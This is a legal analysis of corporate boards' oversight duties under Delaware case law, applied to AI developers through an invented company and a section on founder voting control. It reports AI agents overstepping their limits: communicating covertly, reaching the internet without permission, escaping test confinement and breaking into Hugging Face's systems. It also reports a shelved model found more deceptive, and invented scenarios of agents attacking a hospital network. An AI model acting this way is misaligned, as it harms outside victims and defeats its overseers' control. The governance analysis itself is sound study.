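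One criterion was whether a board committee oversees risk. Stelling and colleagues found such oversight at three of the twelve developers and gave the other nine 10% or less. OpenAI scored 90% because a safety committee of its board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or a risk management committee. Anthropic scored only 25%. Its board approved its safety policy and received reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards (as did its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body), but the policy named no risk committee, so on a strict count only two of the twelve developers had one.

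The developers did much better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%. Most had written down the process but had not given directors a clear part in it. Seven scored zero on internal audit, so their directors had no published assurance that anyone independent of the safety team was checking its work.

These scores cover only published promises. A developer with an excellent board committee would score badly if its framework did not mention the committee, and one that ignored its own framework could still score well, so a low score does not show that directors breached their duty. The scores also describe earlier documents, including Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. They predate SB 53, under which a promise of board review could now bind a large developer.

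### A design for Wrenmoor

The design below follows the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings where they apply. It goes further than the oversight duty requires in places, especially on the power to delay a release.

The board first has to decide who will oversee model safety. A company that sells only AI models should have a separate safety committee, with a charter that names model safety. The audit committee already meets regularly and knows the company's lawyers and auditors, but Boeing's audit committee had a general responsibility for risk and spent its time on money and production. The safety committee's charter should cover models in testing as well as those on sale, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. Teague and her head of research should not be members, because the committee will check their work. Some members should understand AI or have managed safety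 in another dangerous industry. People with AI expertise may have ties to Wrenmoor or its rivals, so the board may have to accept engineers from aviation or nuclear power who need time to learn the technology.

Next, the board must decide what managers have to report. It could trust them to pass on whatever seems important, as Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards did. A written list is safer, because a manager who leaves something out is then breaking a rule and can't call it a matter of judgment. If the list is too long, though, the directors will stop reading. Wrenmoor's might look like this:

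| Event | Who reports it | When the committee must hear |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm or a near miss involving a model, or the theft of a model | Head of safety | Within 24 hours, with a fuller report after a week |
| An incident that Wrenmoor must report to a government | General counsel | No later than the government does |
| A test showing a dangerous new capability, or a safeguard that testers can easily get around | Head of testing | Within three days, and always before release |
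| A decision to skip, shorten or waive a safety test | The executive who made it | Before the decision takes effect |
| Trends in incidents, test results and unfinished repairs | Head of safety | Every quarter |

Under the third row, the directors would have heard about the weak safeguard in the hospital attack before release.

A report written within a day will contain mistakes, and managers may prefer to wait until they understand what happened. But other 737 MAXs were still flying during the week that Boeing's directors waited to hear from Muilenburg, and millions of people can keep using an AI model while its developer investigates. A short notice followed by a full report warns directors early without forcing managers to guess at causes. The 24-hour deadline for the most serious events also matches the shortest one in SB 53.

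Safety staff need a way to reach directors without going through the people they are worried about. Wrenmoor could hire an ombudsperson, but Boeing's reported to its chief safety officer, which left a manager between employees and the board. It would be better for the head of safety to meet the committee regularly without Teague in the room, and for other staff to have a confidential channel to the committee's chair. Anthropic's policy had something close to this. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for letting employees report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, and for planning to send complaints about that officer to directors. One drawback of direct access is that staff may use it to reopen arguments they have lost. Wrenmoor could also require the committee's consent before Teague dismisses the head of safety or cuts that person's pay.

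The hardest choice is whether the committee can stop a release. Wrenmoor could limit it to giving advice, let it delay a release for a fixed period, or give it a veto. Advice is easy to ignore. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises on releases, but the company's framework lets its leaders decide without the group. A veto would give a few part-time directors the last word on the company's main source of income, and they might use it too cautiously or be too afraid of the cost to use it at all. A delay of up to 30 days, after which the full board must vote, seems the best compromise. It gives the committee time to order more tests and makes all nine directors decide on the record. If they then approve the release, the business judgment rule will normally protect them.

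Finally, the committee needs good minutes. Commenting on the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their oversight in a form they can give to shareholders who ask for records. Boeing had handed over more than 630,000 pages before the shareholders filed their main complaint, and Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that any evidence that would have helped the directors but was missing from those pages did not exist. Without a written record, directors who did their job can't show that they asked anything. Some lawyers might prefer brief minutes, because a detailed record of warnings can help a shareholder prove that directors knew about a danger. Wrenmoor's minutes should still list the safety reports the committee read, its main questions, what it decided and why, and when it will check the result.

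### Officers' own duty to report

Directors can act only on what officers tell them. Boeing's shareholders had also sued its officers, who argued that Delaware law did not recognise oversight claims against them. Zurn dismissed those claims without ruling on that argument, because the shareholders had not explained why the board couldn't decide for itself whether to sue the officers.

The Court of Chancery settled whether officers also owe the oversight duty in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). McDonald's shareholders accused its global head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Laster, who later decided the Meta case, held that officers do owe the duty, generally within their own areas of responsibility. They must try in good faith to gather information about those areas and report red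 flags upwards. They would have to report a problem elsewhere in the company only if it were especially serious. As with directors, a shareholder must prove bad faith. This ruling did not find Fairhurst liable either, and Laster later dismissed the case.

At Wrenmoor, the head of safety would have to pass on the testers' warning about the weak safeguard. The chief financial officer would not have to monitor safety tests, but could not quietly cut the testing budget after learning that the cut would break the law. As chief executive, Teague is responsible for the whole company, so she owes the duty as an officer as well as a director. Owning most of the votes does not reduce that duty.

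### Signs that a system exists only on paper

Because directors only have to try, a company may be tempted to create a committee and do little else. This doesn't always succeed. Boeing's lawyers pointed to an audit committee, a yearly review of major risks and a way to report ethics complaints, and Zurn found that none of them was set up to deal with aircraft safety. The records of both companies suggest what a Wrenmoor director, or a shareholder reading the minutes, should look for:

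- **Safety appears mainly as a slogan.** Boeing's board saw slides that called safety an "enduring value", next to plans for faster production.
- **The figures measure the wrong kind of safety.** When Muilenburg first added safety figures to his monthly report, they counted injuries and lost working days among staff. An AI developer could similarly report how many offensive answers its model gives and leave out whether it can break into networks.
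- **Directors don't turn up.** After the second crash, Boeing set up a temporary committee to review its safety practices. At more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions, only one director attended.
- **All the news is good.** Testers at a company like Wrenmoor find flaws all the time. If a year of reports to the board contains none, someone is probably removing them.
- **Nothing changes after a bad report.** In March 2015, with people already ill and a second recall under way, Blue Bell's directors passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and encouraging everyone to make good ice cream.

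## Responding to warnings about a model

A board with a good reporting system will receive bad news, and directors who have read it can no longer claim they didn't know. But most bad news about a complicated product doesn't require a board to step in. The Court of Chancery issued two rulings in 2026 on when it does. In January it let claims go forward against directors of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage. In August it dismissed the claims against Boeing's directors over the door plug.

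### What eXp's directors did

Glenn Sanford founded eXp, ran it and chaired its board. In December 2020 he and three other shareholders, who together owned about half the company, agreed to vote as a group. eXp's agents earn part of the income of the agents they recruit, so successful recruiters make money for everyone above them, including Sanford. A shareholder who sued alleged that two of these recruiters had been drugging and raping other agents at company events since at least 2018.

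The account of the warnings in McCormick (2026), in *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*, rests on the shareholder's unproven allegations:

- **September 2020.** An agent posted on Facebook that someone had drugged her at an eXp event, and seven other women replied with similar accounts. eXp ended one recruiter's contract but went on paying him. It kept the other, because a colleague had threatened to leave with about a fifth of the company's agents if both men went.
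- **October 2020.** An agent sent three executives, one of them a director, an eleven-page memo describing at least seven incidents.
- **March 2021.** An agent emailed the whole board to report that another agent had sexually assaulted her.
- **April 2022.** A woman wrote to several directors that a date-rape drug had become part of the company's culture. One director, who had by then heard from twenty agents, passed on advice from the company's outside lawyers to commission an independent investigation.

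The board adopted none of that director's seven recommendations. It began an internal investigation led by five employees, but nothing changed. Sanford allegedly told her that the matter would be a "three-to-five day newspaper phenomenon", and a board committee decided not to renominate her. eXp suspended the second recruiter in February 2023, the day after four agents sued and a few days after he qualified to keep his share of other agents' income.

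The directors conceded that they knew of the misconduct by April 2022, but argued that the woman's email was "conclusory rhetoric" and that they had responded to it in good faith. McCormick answered that if the board found the email vague, it could have asked for details. She thought the responses "so weak" that they suggested a bad-faith decision to do nothing meaningful. The directors also pointed out that no board minutes mentioned the early complaints. She still found it reasonable to infer that the board had known about them, given how many people had complained and how serious their complaints were.

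McCormick dismissed a claim that Sanford's voting group had breached an oversight duty as controlling shareholders. No Delaware case had recognised such a duty, and she feared that it would push controllers to second-guess the board constantly. Sanford still had to answer claims as a director and officer, and so would Teague at Wrenmoor.

### What Boeing's directors did

In January 2024, a Boeing jet lost a door plug and made a safe emergency landing with eight people slightly hurt. Its fuselage had arrived from a supplier with faulty rivets. To replace them, workers at Boeing's factory removed the four bolts that held the plug in place. They never put the bolts back or recorded removing them. About two months after the accident, federal regulators announced that they had found 97 alleged breaches of their rules by Boeing and its supplier. Accident investigators later blamed "systemic nonconformance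 issues".

Boeing's shareholders had obtained the board's papers and filled 95 pages with what they called red flags. The directors had read about inexperienced workers, defective parts, debris left inside aircraft, missing tools and poor records. Zurn dismissed the suit because she saw no sign of bad faith. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and reports of problems usually also described what managers were doing about them. After the blowout, the board's safety committee met within a day and twice more in the following week, and arranged for some of its members to join a factory inspection.

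Lawyers disagree about whether Zurn's Boeing ruling changed the law. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think it takes a narrower view of the oversight duty than other recent rulings. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, think it applies the traditional view. The eXp and Boeing rulings are easy to reconcile on their facts, since eXp's directors allegedly did almost nothing and Boeing's did a great deal, but harder to reconcile on how much a board must ask when a warning is vague.

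### What turns a warning into a red flag

A warning counts as a red flag only if directors saw it and it showed what was wrong. Zurn wrote that a red flag has to reveal "a need to act so clear" that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty. Boeing's board papers mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the aviation regulator. The shareholders said these concerned workers' failure to record the parts they removed, which was one of the failures behind the blowout. But the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the letters and notices were about, so Zurn did not count them as red flags.

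Zurn's reasoning is hard to reconcile with McCormick's. She expected eXp's directors to ask for more detail about an email they considered vague, while Zurn did not fault Boeing's directors for possibly never asking what the notices concerned. The email described drugging at named events, which is far more specific than a line about regulatory notices. Even so, a manager who reads Zurn's ruling could conclude that vague reports protect the board. An AI developer's directors would be unwise to rely on this. If Wrenmoor's board papers mention "two containment events", a director should ask what got out and where it went.

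A warning must also point to something serious enough. In *TransUnion* (2024), a case about a credit bureau, the court wrote that the ignored risks "must be legal violations". Zurn quoted that phrase in a footnote, but in her main text she used a broader standard from a 2023 ruling about Walmart, which is met if the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". She didn't need to choose between them. The choice could decide a case about AI, because testing might show that a model is likely to cause a disaster that no statute covers. That result could be a red flag under the broader standard, but under the narrower one it would be a warning about business risk, which directors may weigh as they like.

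The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, suggests that physical danger matters more than any of this. It says the oversight claims that survive all seem to involve bodily harm or the threat of it, as with contaminated ice cream, air crashes and sexual assault. This pattern helps predict how judges react, but it is not a rule. The claim against Clovis survived mainly because the company misreported how well a drug worked, and a claim against directors of Regions Bank over unlawful overdraft fees survived in 2025.

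The warning must resemble the harm that followed. Although the debris, tools and unapproved parts were all signs of careless manufacturing, Zurn rejected the reports about them because nobody had shown that these problems contributed to the blowout. If judges were equally strict about AI, directors of AI developers would benefit, because models change every few months and often fail in new ways. A report that a model had lied to its testers might not count as a warning that it would break into a network, but a report that it had left its test environment without permission probably would, even if it got out by a different route the second time.

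Several weak warnings may add up to a strong one. According to Yim and colleagues, McCormick accepted this in the Regions Bank case, *Brewer v. Turner*. She also treated a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag, although courts had usually regarded such complaints as mere accusations. Boeing's shareholders had far more than several warnings, but this did not help them. Zurn agreed with their opponents that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A shareholder would do better to pick out three reports of the same failure than to list every problem the board heard about.

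### Failed efforts and deliberate lawbreaking

Directors who learn of a red flag must respond in good faith, but their response doesn't have to succeed. TransUnion's shareholders sued over how the company had handled an order from the federal consumer-finance regulator. The board had begun work on the order "almost immediately" and had followed its outside lawyers' advice. Some problems took longer to fix, and the directors received regular updates on those. The court rejected the claim. It distinguished a flawed effort from conscious disregard of duty, and found an even wider gap between "imperfect compliance and purposeful lawbreaking".

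How quickly a board responds to warnings affects its directors' risk of liability. McCormick compared eXp's board with others that had avoided liability. The directors of the camera maker GoPro recalled a faulty product within days of seeing videos of the defect. McDonald's directors responded within a month with a new harassment policy, a hotline, training and outside advice. eXp's board took nearly two years to begin even an internal investigation.

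*Oversight Failures on Workplace Misconduct Can Support Fiduciary Duty Claims*, by Berchem and Lian, advises boards to commission independent investigations, often through outside lawyers, when they receive credible allegations of serious misconduct, and to record their decisions. The same advice suits a safety failure at an AI developer, because the people who designed a test environment, though they know it best, have the most to lose if an investigation finds that it was badly built.

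A quick response won't help directors if their real aim is to preserve revenue. Regions Bank's directors allegedly responded to signs that the bank was breaking the law by letting the practice continue for a year and a half while they worked out how to replace the income, and McCormick held that this could be bad faith. An AI developer's board could face a similar choice if a popular product turned out to violate the company's safety framework. The directors could take a few weeks to design a repair, but if they knew that the law required them to stop selling the product unchanged, they could not continue until a replacement was ready.

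The worst case is a board that plans to break the law. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive dominated the board, knowingly broke mine-safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. In *In re Massey Energy Co.* (2011) the Court of Chancery found the claim plausible. A later ruling described Massey's leaders as having "made a business out of breaking the law".

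Boeing's shareholders similarly argued that the board had approved production targets that the factories could not meet safely or legally. Zurn wrote that they had not shown the targets to be illegal, and that Boeing had delayed production increases when defects or regulators required it. An ambitious release date for an AI model is much like a production target, so Teague can push her staff to finish by June. But if she tells them to skip a test that the law requires, and the directors agree, the directors' case is much closer to *Massey* than to *Boeing*.

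### Does the Boeing ruling reward paperwork?

Boeing's directors met often about safety, but the results were poor. After the two crashes, the company promised regulators and prosecutors that it would improve, and after the blowout, prosecutors concluded that it had broken its agreement with them. According to the ruling, the directors read for two years that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps. Efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement", according to the 2023 report, but Zurn still treated it as a problem that managers were working on. A cynical board could conclude that it is safe from liability as long as managers list a corrective action beside each problem they report.

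Yim and colleagues don't go that far, but they point out that Zurn gave the directors credit for their attention to safety even where it had achieved little. They also note that the case was weak because nobody had shown that the board chose to break the law or delay obeying it, and because the blowout had caused only minor injuries.

The usual reply is that holding directors liable for a failed effort would be worse, because careful lawyers would then tell boards to ask for fewer reports, and a director who had read nothing would be safer than one who had read everything. Almost all of the shareholders' 95 pages came from reports that the directors had asked for. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many large companies, welcomed the ruling as confirmation that a documented, good-faith effort still protects directors.

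The reply is a convincing defence of the bad-faith standard, but it doesn't explain why a judge should accept a corrective plan at face value after two years without progress. A court could avoid both accepting every plan and punishing every failure by asking whether the directors could tell if the plan was working, and what they did when it wasn't. Boeing might have passed that test, since its managers had looked for the causes of the false certifications, found that workers misunderstood the process, and increased training. But a board whose papers showed the same plan and the same failure every quarter should not pass.

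### OpenAI's agents and the warnings before July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and the incident shows how these rules might apply to an AI developer. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The first signs came about two months before the break-in. In May, agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving messages for one another, and on May 26 one of them reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours late that month. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. A security team repaired it, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the failure did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they did not understand what had caused it. By July 8 the agents were online again.

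The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a worried customer. An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate on July 19, and on July 20 it found that its own agents were the intruders. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode a "significant security incident".

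OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but it was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which would help a shareholder's lawyer much more than the wording in its full technical report. Forlini quotes that report, published the same day, as saying that the signals "could have" done so.

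OpenAI has admitted this. California's attorney general also alleges that the company did not disclose most of the times it lost control of agents in testing, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

OpenAI's account does not cover what its directors knew before July 19. If nobody had told them anything, a claim that they ignored a red flag would fail, because the board does not automatically know what an engineering team saw in May. A shareholder would have to argue instead that the board had no real reporting system for model safety, which would be difficult at a company whose board has a safety committee. If the late-May observations did reach that committee, the red-flag claim would be stronger, because the warning was specific and closely matched the harm that followed. But the directors could answer that the warning described a contained problem in a test and did not suggest an attack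 on another company.

After July 21 no director could plausibly have missed the warning. It clearly pointed to serious harm, whether or not the courts find it illegal. The question would then be how the company responded, and OpenAI did a lot. It locked away the model that had led the break-in, stopped the tests and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It delayed its largest training run until August 28 and wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

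OpenAI also brought in outsiders, which eXp's board had refused to do. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out May and June, when staff missed the early signs. A board that wanted to know why nobody had raised the alarm would also need a review of those two months.

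On July 31, news reports revealed that OpenAI's investigation had found other cases of agents breaking out of confinement, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Finds More AI Agents Have Broken Confinement* (2026). In September, agents escaped from a secure test environment again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after July were inadequate and that it had stopped training again.

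On these facts, a suit against OpenAI's directors for ignoring red flags would probably fail. Two pauses in training are expensive, and a court would struggle to call them nominal. The September escape suggests that the first response was flawed, but a flawed response is excusable under *TransUnion*. Each repeat incident, however, makes the warning clearer and a closer match to any later incident. If directors approved a restart after September without asking why the July repairs had failed, they would have a weaker defence the next time.

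Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. The oversight duty leaves room for both decisions. When directors learn of an accident at another developer, they learn of a general risk, and Zurn held that general risks are not red flags. Wrenmoor's directors still have good reason to ask whether their own test environments have the same weakness. If so, they have a specific warning about their own company.

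### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

About a week after the September escape, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of a warning from internal safety tests, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

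In May a team had seen agents misbehave, but the leaders who would have to deal with the consequences did not hear about it. In September the model failed to meet a standard required for release, so nobody had to decide whether the result was alarming enough to mention. OpenAI had been moving toward such requirements since the summer. It had introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, that could block even internal use.

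News reports credit the company with the decision and describe no role for its board. Directors don't have to make such decisions themselves, but the oversight duty requires them to pay attention if managers want to override the result. If OpenAI's executives had asked the board to approve the release anyway, directors who had studied the results could have agreed as a matter of business judgment, unless the company's published framework barred the release.

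### Five reports to Wrenmoor's board

The following reports are invented. Wrenmoor has promised in its safety framework to monitor every test in which agents could reach the internet, and California's SB 53 requires it to keep that promise.

| Date | What the directors read | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2027 | In the last quarter, agents in tests tried 14 times to open files outside their task. Wrenmoor's controls stopped every attempt. | No breach. This is a general risk, and the controls are working. |
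| March 2 | An agent reached the internet for 40 minutes during a test. Engineers have closed the gap, and nobody outside the company was affected. | Probably no breach. A careful director would ask for proof that the repair works, but failing to ask is carelessness. |
| April 20 | A second agent got out in the same way and tried to enter a hospital group's network. The March repair had failed. The head of safety adds that Wrenmoor is not monitoring these tests as its framework requires. | **Inaction becomes bad faith here**, if the directors understand the report and let the tests go on unmonitored. |
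| May 4 | Teague explains that monitoring would delay the next model by six weeks and cost $90 million in sales. She proposes to do without it until the launch. | Plain bad faith. The directors would be knowingly letting the company break the law for money. |
| May 28 | Agents have broken into the hospital group's network. Its hospitals are turning emergency patients away. | The harm has happened, and the April report described almost exactly how it would. |

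Unlike the March report, the April report describes a repeated failure, names a likely victim, and states that Wrenmoor is breaking a specific legal duty. The directors could stop the tests, order the monitoring switched on, or give managers a few days to explain and then check the answer. They don't have to solve the problem that afternoon. But a month is too long to leave agents running when they have already tried to enter a hospital's network, even if it might be reasonable for rewriting a harassment policy.

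If the directors had ordered monitoring on April 21 and the engineers had set it up badly, *TransUnion* would probably protect the board, even though the agents would still have reached the hospitals and patients would have suffered just as much. The directors would also have a good defence if the May attack had come from criminals using a model that Wrenmoor already sold, because the April report concerned agents escaping from tests. If Wrenmoor's framework had never promised monitoring, the April report would reveal no breach of it. A shareholder would then have to persuade a judge that a warning of serious harm is enough without any illegality.

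If a director wants the tests stopped in April and the other eight disagree, she should put her objection in writing and make sure the minutes include it. At eXp, the minutes left out the warnings of the director who pressed for an independent investigation. She lost her seat, but the shareholder who sued other directors did not sue her.

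## How founder control changes what a board will do

The eXp director who pressed for an independent investigation kept her seat until a committee declined to renominate her. A Wrenmoor director who did the same might be removed within a week, because Delaware's default rules let Nora Teague remove any director by signing a written consent for her own shares. She may never do so, but her directors and anyone she invites to join the board know that she can.

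### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's equity, all in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder has *ks* votes for every 1 − *s* votes that the others have, so the founder's share of the vote is

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

A founder who owns 10% of the equity in ten-vote shares has 52.6% of the votes if all other shares carry one vote. With *k* votes per founder share, any stake above 1/(*k* + 1) gives the founder a majority. That threshold is 9.1% for ten-vote shares and 4.8% for twenty-vote shares.

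Teague's 15% stake gives her 63.8% of the votes. Wrenmoor could increase the number of one-vote shares by about three-quarters to pay for computing power before she lost her majority. If it issued non-voting shares instead, she would keep her majority however many it issued.

The founders of three large AI developers have similar control:

| Company | Founders | Share of equity | Share of votes |
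|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13.5% | About 61% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 11.2% of the shares that carry votes | 52.7% |
| SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 | Elon Musk | About 46% | 82.4% |

Meta's figures are calculated from the turnout that Meta (2026) reported after its annual meeting in May. The ten-vote shares at the meeting, nearly all of which Zuckerberg owns, made up about 13.5% of all Meta's shares and carried about 61% of the votes. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts his voting power at just over 61%.

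Alphabet's proxy statement (2026), the document it sends shareholders before a vote, lists Page with 27.4% of the votes and Brin with 25.3%, so neither has a majority alone. The equity figure in the table covers only voting shares, because Alphabet's ownership table leaves out a third class that has no votes.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. The share counts in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) show that Musk would have held just under a majority of the votes if every share had carried one vote.

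Unequal voting rights are becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the US had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has since joined these companies, with a single share that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

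### What control does to a board

A board's strongest power over a chief executive is the power to fire him, but SpaceX's directors can't fire Musk. Under the company's charter, only the holders of its ten-vote shares can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns about 92% of those shares. The same holders elect 51% of the board on their own. Musk's majority of the total votes lets him choose the other directors too. If he lost that majority, the ten-vote holders' right to elect 51% of the board would still matter, because it lasts as long as any ten-vote share exists.

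If SpaceX's directors received a report like Wrenmoor's in April, about agents trying to enter a hospital group's network, they could order the tests stopped, hire investigators, inform a regulator or resign. But they could not replace Musk if he refused to carry out their order. Even a safety committee with an excellent charter can therefore depend on the goodwill of the person it is supposed to oversee.

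Most founders will never need to remove a director, because they choose the directors. A founder who wants a quiet board can pick friends, admirers and people too busy to read the papers they are sent. Directors also have reason to stay on good terms with whoever reappoints them. Alphabet pays most of its outside directors $75,000 a year in cash and grants them $350,000 in stock. Many directors of large companies are rich enough not to need the money, and some would resign rather than approve something dangerous. But even an honest director can decide that another argument with the founder isn't worth having.

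Stock-exchange rules usually limit a founder's choice of directors, but they exempt companies in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. On Nasdaq, such a "controlled company" needs neither a majority of independent directors nor independent committees to choose director candidates and set executives' pay. SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions. It still needs an independent audit committee, although Boeing's experience suggests an audit committee may not pay much attention to product safety. The exemptions are optional, and seven of Alphabet's ten board nominees in 2026 were independent.

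Outside shareholders can put proposals to a vote, and several recent ones concerned safety. One of the ten that Alphabet's shareholders submitted in 2026 asked for changes in how the board oversees AI. The directors opposed it, saying that the whole board was already responsible for the risks of AI, that existing committees covered the details, and that the directors had enough technical knowledge to manage without a prescribed structure. That answer may be reasonable, but Page and Brin could decide the vote either way, and all ten proposals failed. Another of the ten, a request to give every share one vote, received about 31% of the votes. Since the ten-vote shares carry 59% of the total, most of the other votes must have supported it.

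Investors with more than $800 million of Meta stock asked for a report on whether the company could link executives' pay to children's safety. A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta in March to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms, and ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, cited that order in support of the proposal. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* reported that the outside investors' proposals failed at the annual meeting.

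Votes on shareholder proposals are usually advisory, so a company could ignore even a proposal that passed. They work by embarrassing directors, who don't like to tell the public that most of their shareholders disagree with them. When a founder has 61% of the votes, the published total doesn't show how the other shareholders voted. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) therefore urged Meta's shareholders to support a proposal to report voting results separately for each class of shares. Separate reporting wouldn't change the outcome of any vote, but it would make it harder for an outside director at Meta to claim that investors were content.

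SpaceX has made shareholder proposals much harder to submit. A shareholder must own at least $1 million of its voting shares, or 3% of them, for six months, and must ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders except Musk together hold less than 18%, so nobody can meet that condition without asking Musk. Proposals may become rarer at other companies too. Headlines collected on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page in November 2026 refer to a plan to repeal Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot.

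Founder control also removes the threat that outsiders will replace the directors or managers. In 2021 a small investment fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because the large index-fund managers supported its candidates. If Wrenmoor's safety record were terrible, a fund with a much larger stake could persuade every other shareholder and still lose to Teague. A rival couldn't buy the company and install better managers unless she agreed to sell. Her directors still have to worry about lawsuits and their reputations, but only she can vote them out.

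The Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large pension funds and other investors, objected to much of this in a letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The Council prefers one vote per share. Failing that, it wants unequal votes to end within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. SpaceX's structure has no time limit. The Council also asked for a board that is at least two-thirds independent, and for either an independent chair or a lead director with real authority over what the board discusses and reads.

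### What a controlling shareholder owes

Shareholders can normally vote in their own interest, and Teague does not have to sell her shares just because others would gain. But under Delaware law, controlling shareholders owe some duties. Since March 2025, the state's corporate statute has recognised three kinds of controlling shareholder: one with a majority of the votes, one with the right to elect a majority of the board, and one with at least a third of the votes and enough authority over management to have power equivalent to a majority holder's.

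Teague and Zuckerberg clearly meet Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder. Page and Brin may not, because each has less than a third of Alphabet's votes and the statute combines two people's shares only if they have an agreement or understanding to act together. SpaceX is a Texas company, so the definition does not apply to Musk there.

The most developed duties concern deals between controllers and their companies. If Wrenmoor rented a data centre from Teague, a court could review whether the terms were fair, unless independent directors or outside shareholders had approved the deal in the way the statute requires. These duties seldom help with safety, because when Teague releases a model too early, she takes nothing from the other shareholders. Like them, she hopes to gain in proportion to her shares.

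A 2024 ruling about the retailer Sears Hometown addresses this problem more directly. Independent directors planned to liquidate one of the company's main businesses. The controlling shareholder, Edward Lampert, thought this would destroy value, so he used his votes to change the bylaws and remove two directors. Vice Chancellor Laster held that a controller who uses votes to change how a company is run must not harm the company or its other shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Laster found that Lampert had not breached this duty, because Lampert had acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for blocking the plan. Lampert did have to pay damages for a later deal that bought out the other shareholders at too low a price.

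Suppose a majority of Wrenmoor's directors want to delay a model's release by six weeks, and Teague removes two of them. If she honestly believes the delay would let a rival take Wrenmoor's largest customers, the Sears Hometown ruling gives her a good defence. If she removes them because they insist on safety monitoring that the law requires, she is using her votes to keep the company breaking the law, and a court could well find bad faith. Cases between these two are difficult because a founder will nearly always have a business reason for wanting a model released. The 2025 statute also protects controllers from damages for mere carelessness.

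None of this requires a controller to watch for danger, and McCormick declined to create such a duty in the eXp case. Her fear that controllers would second-guess the board is reasonable. If Teague had to monitor Wrenmoor's safety as a shareholder, she would have a legal excuse to demand every report and overrule the safety committee, and the outside directors would have even less influence than they do now.

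But the ruling leaves a gap, because Teague owes the oversight duty as a director and the chief executive, not as a shareholder. If she resigned from both positions and kept her shares, she could go on choosing all nine directors without any duty to find out whether they were doing their jobs. She would lose most of this protection if she kept giving orders from outside, since courts can treat people who run a company in practice as if they held office. A founder who picked a docile board and stayed out of running the company would be much harder to hold liable.

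### OpenAI in 2023

A founder can defeat a board without owning any voting shares. Sam Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI when its directors fired him as chief executive on November 17, 2023. The business was then controlled by a nonprofit whose board had no shareholders. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, who was one of the other two, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

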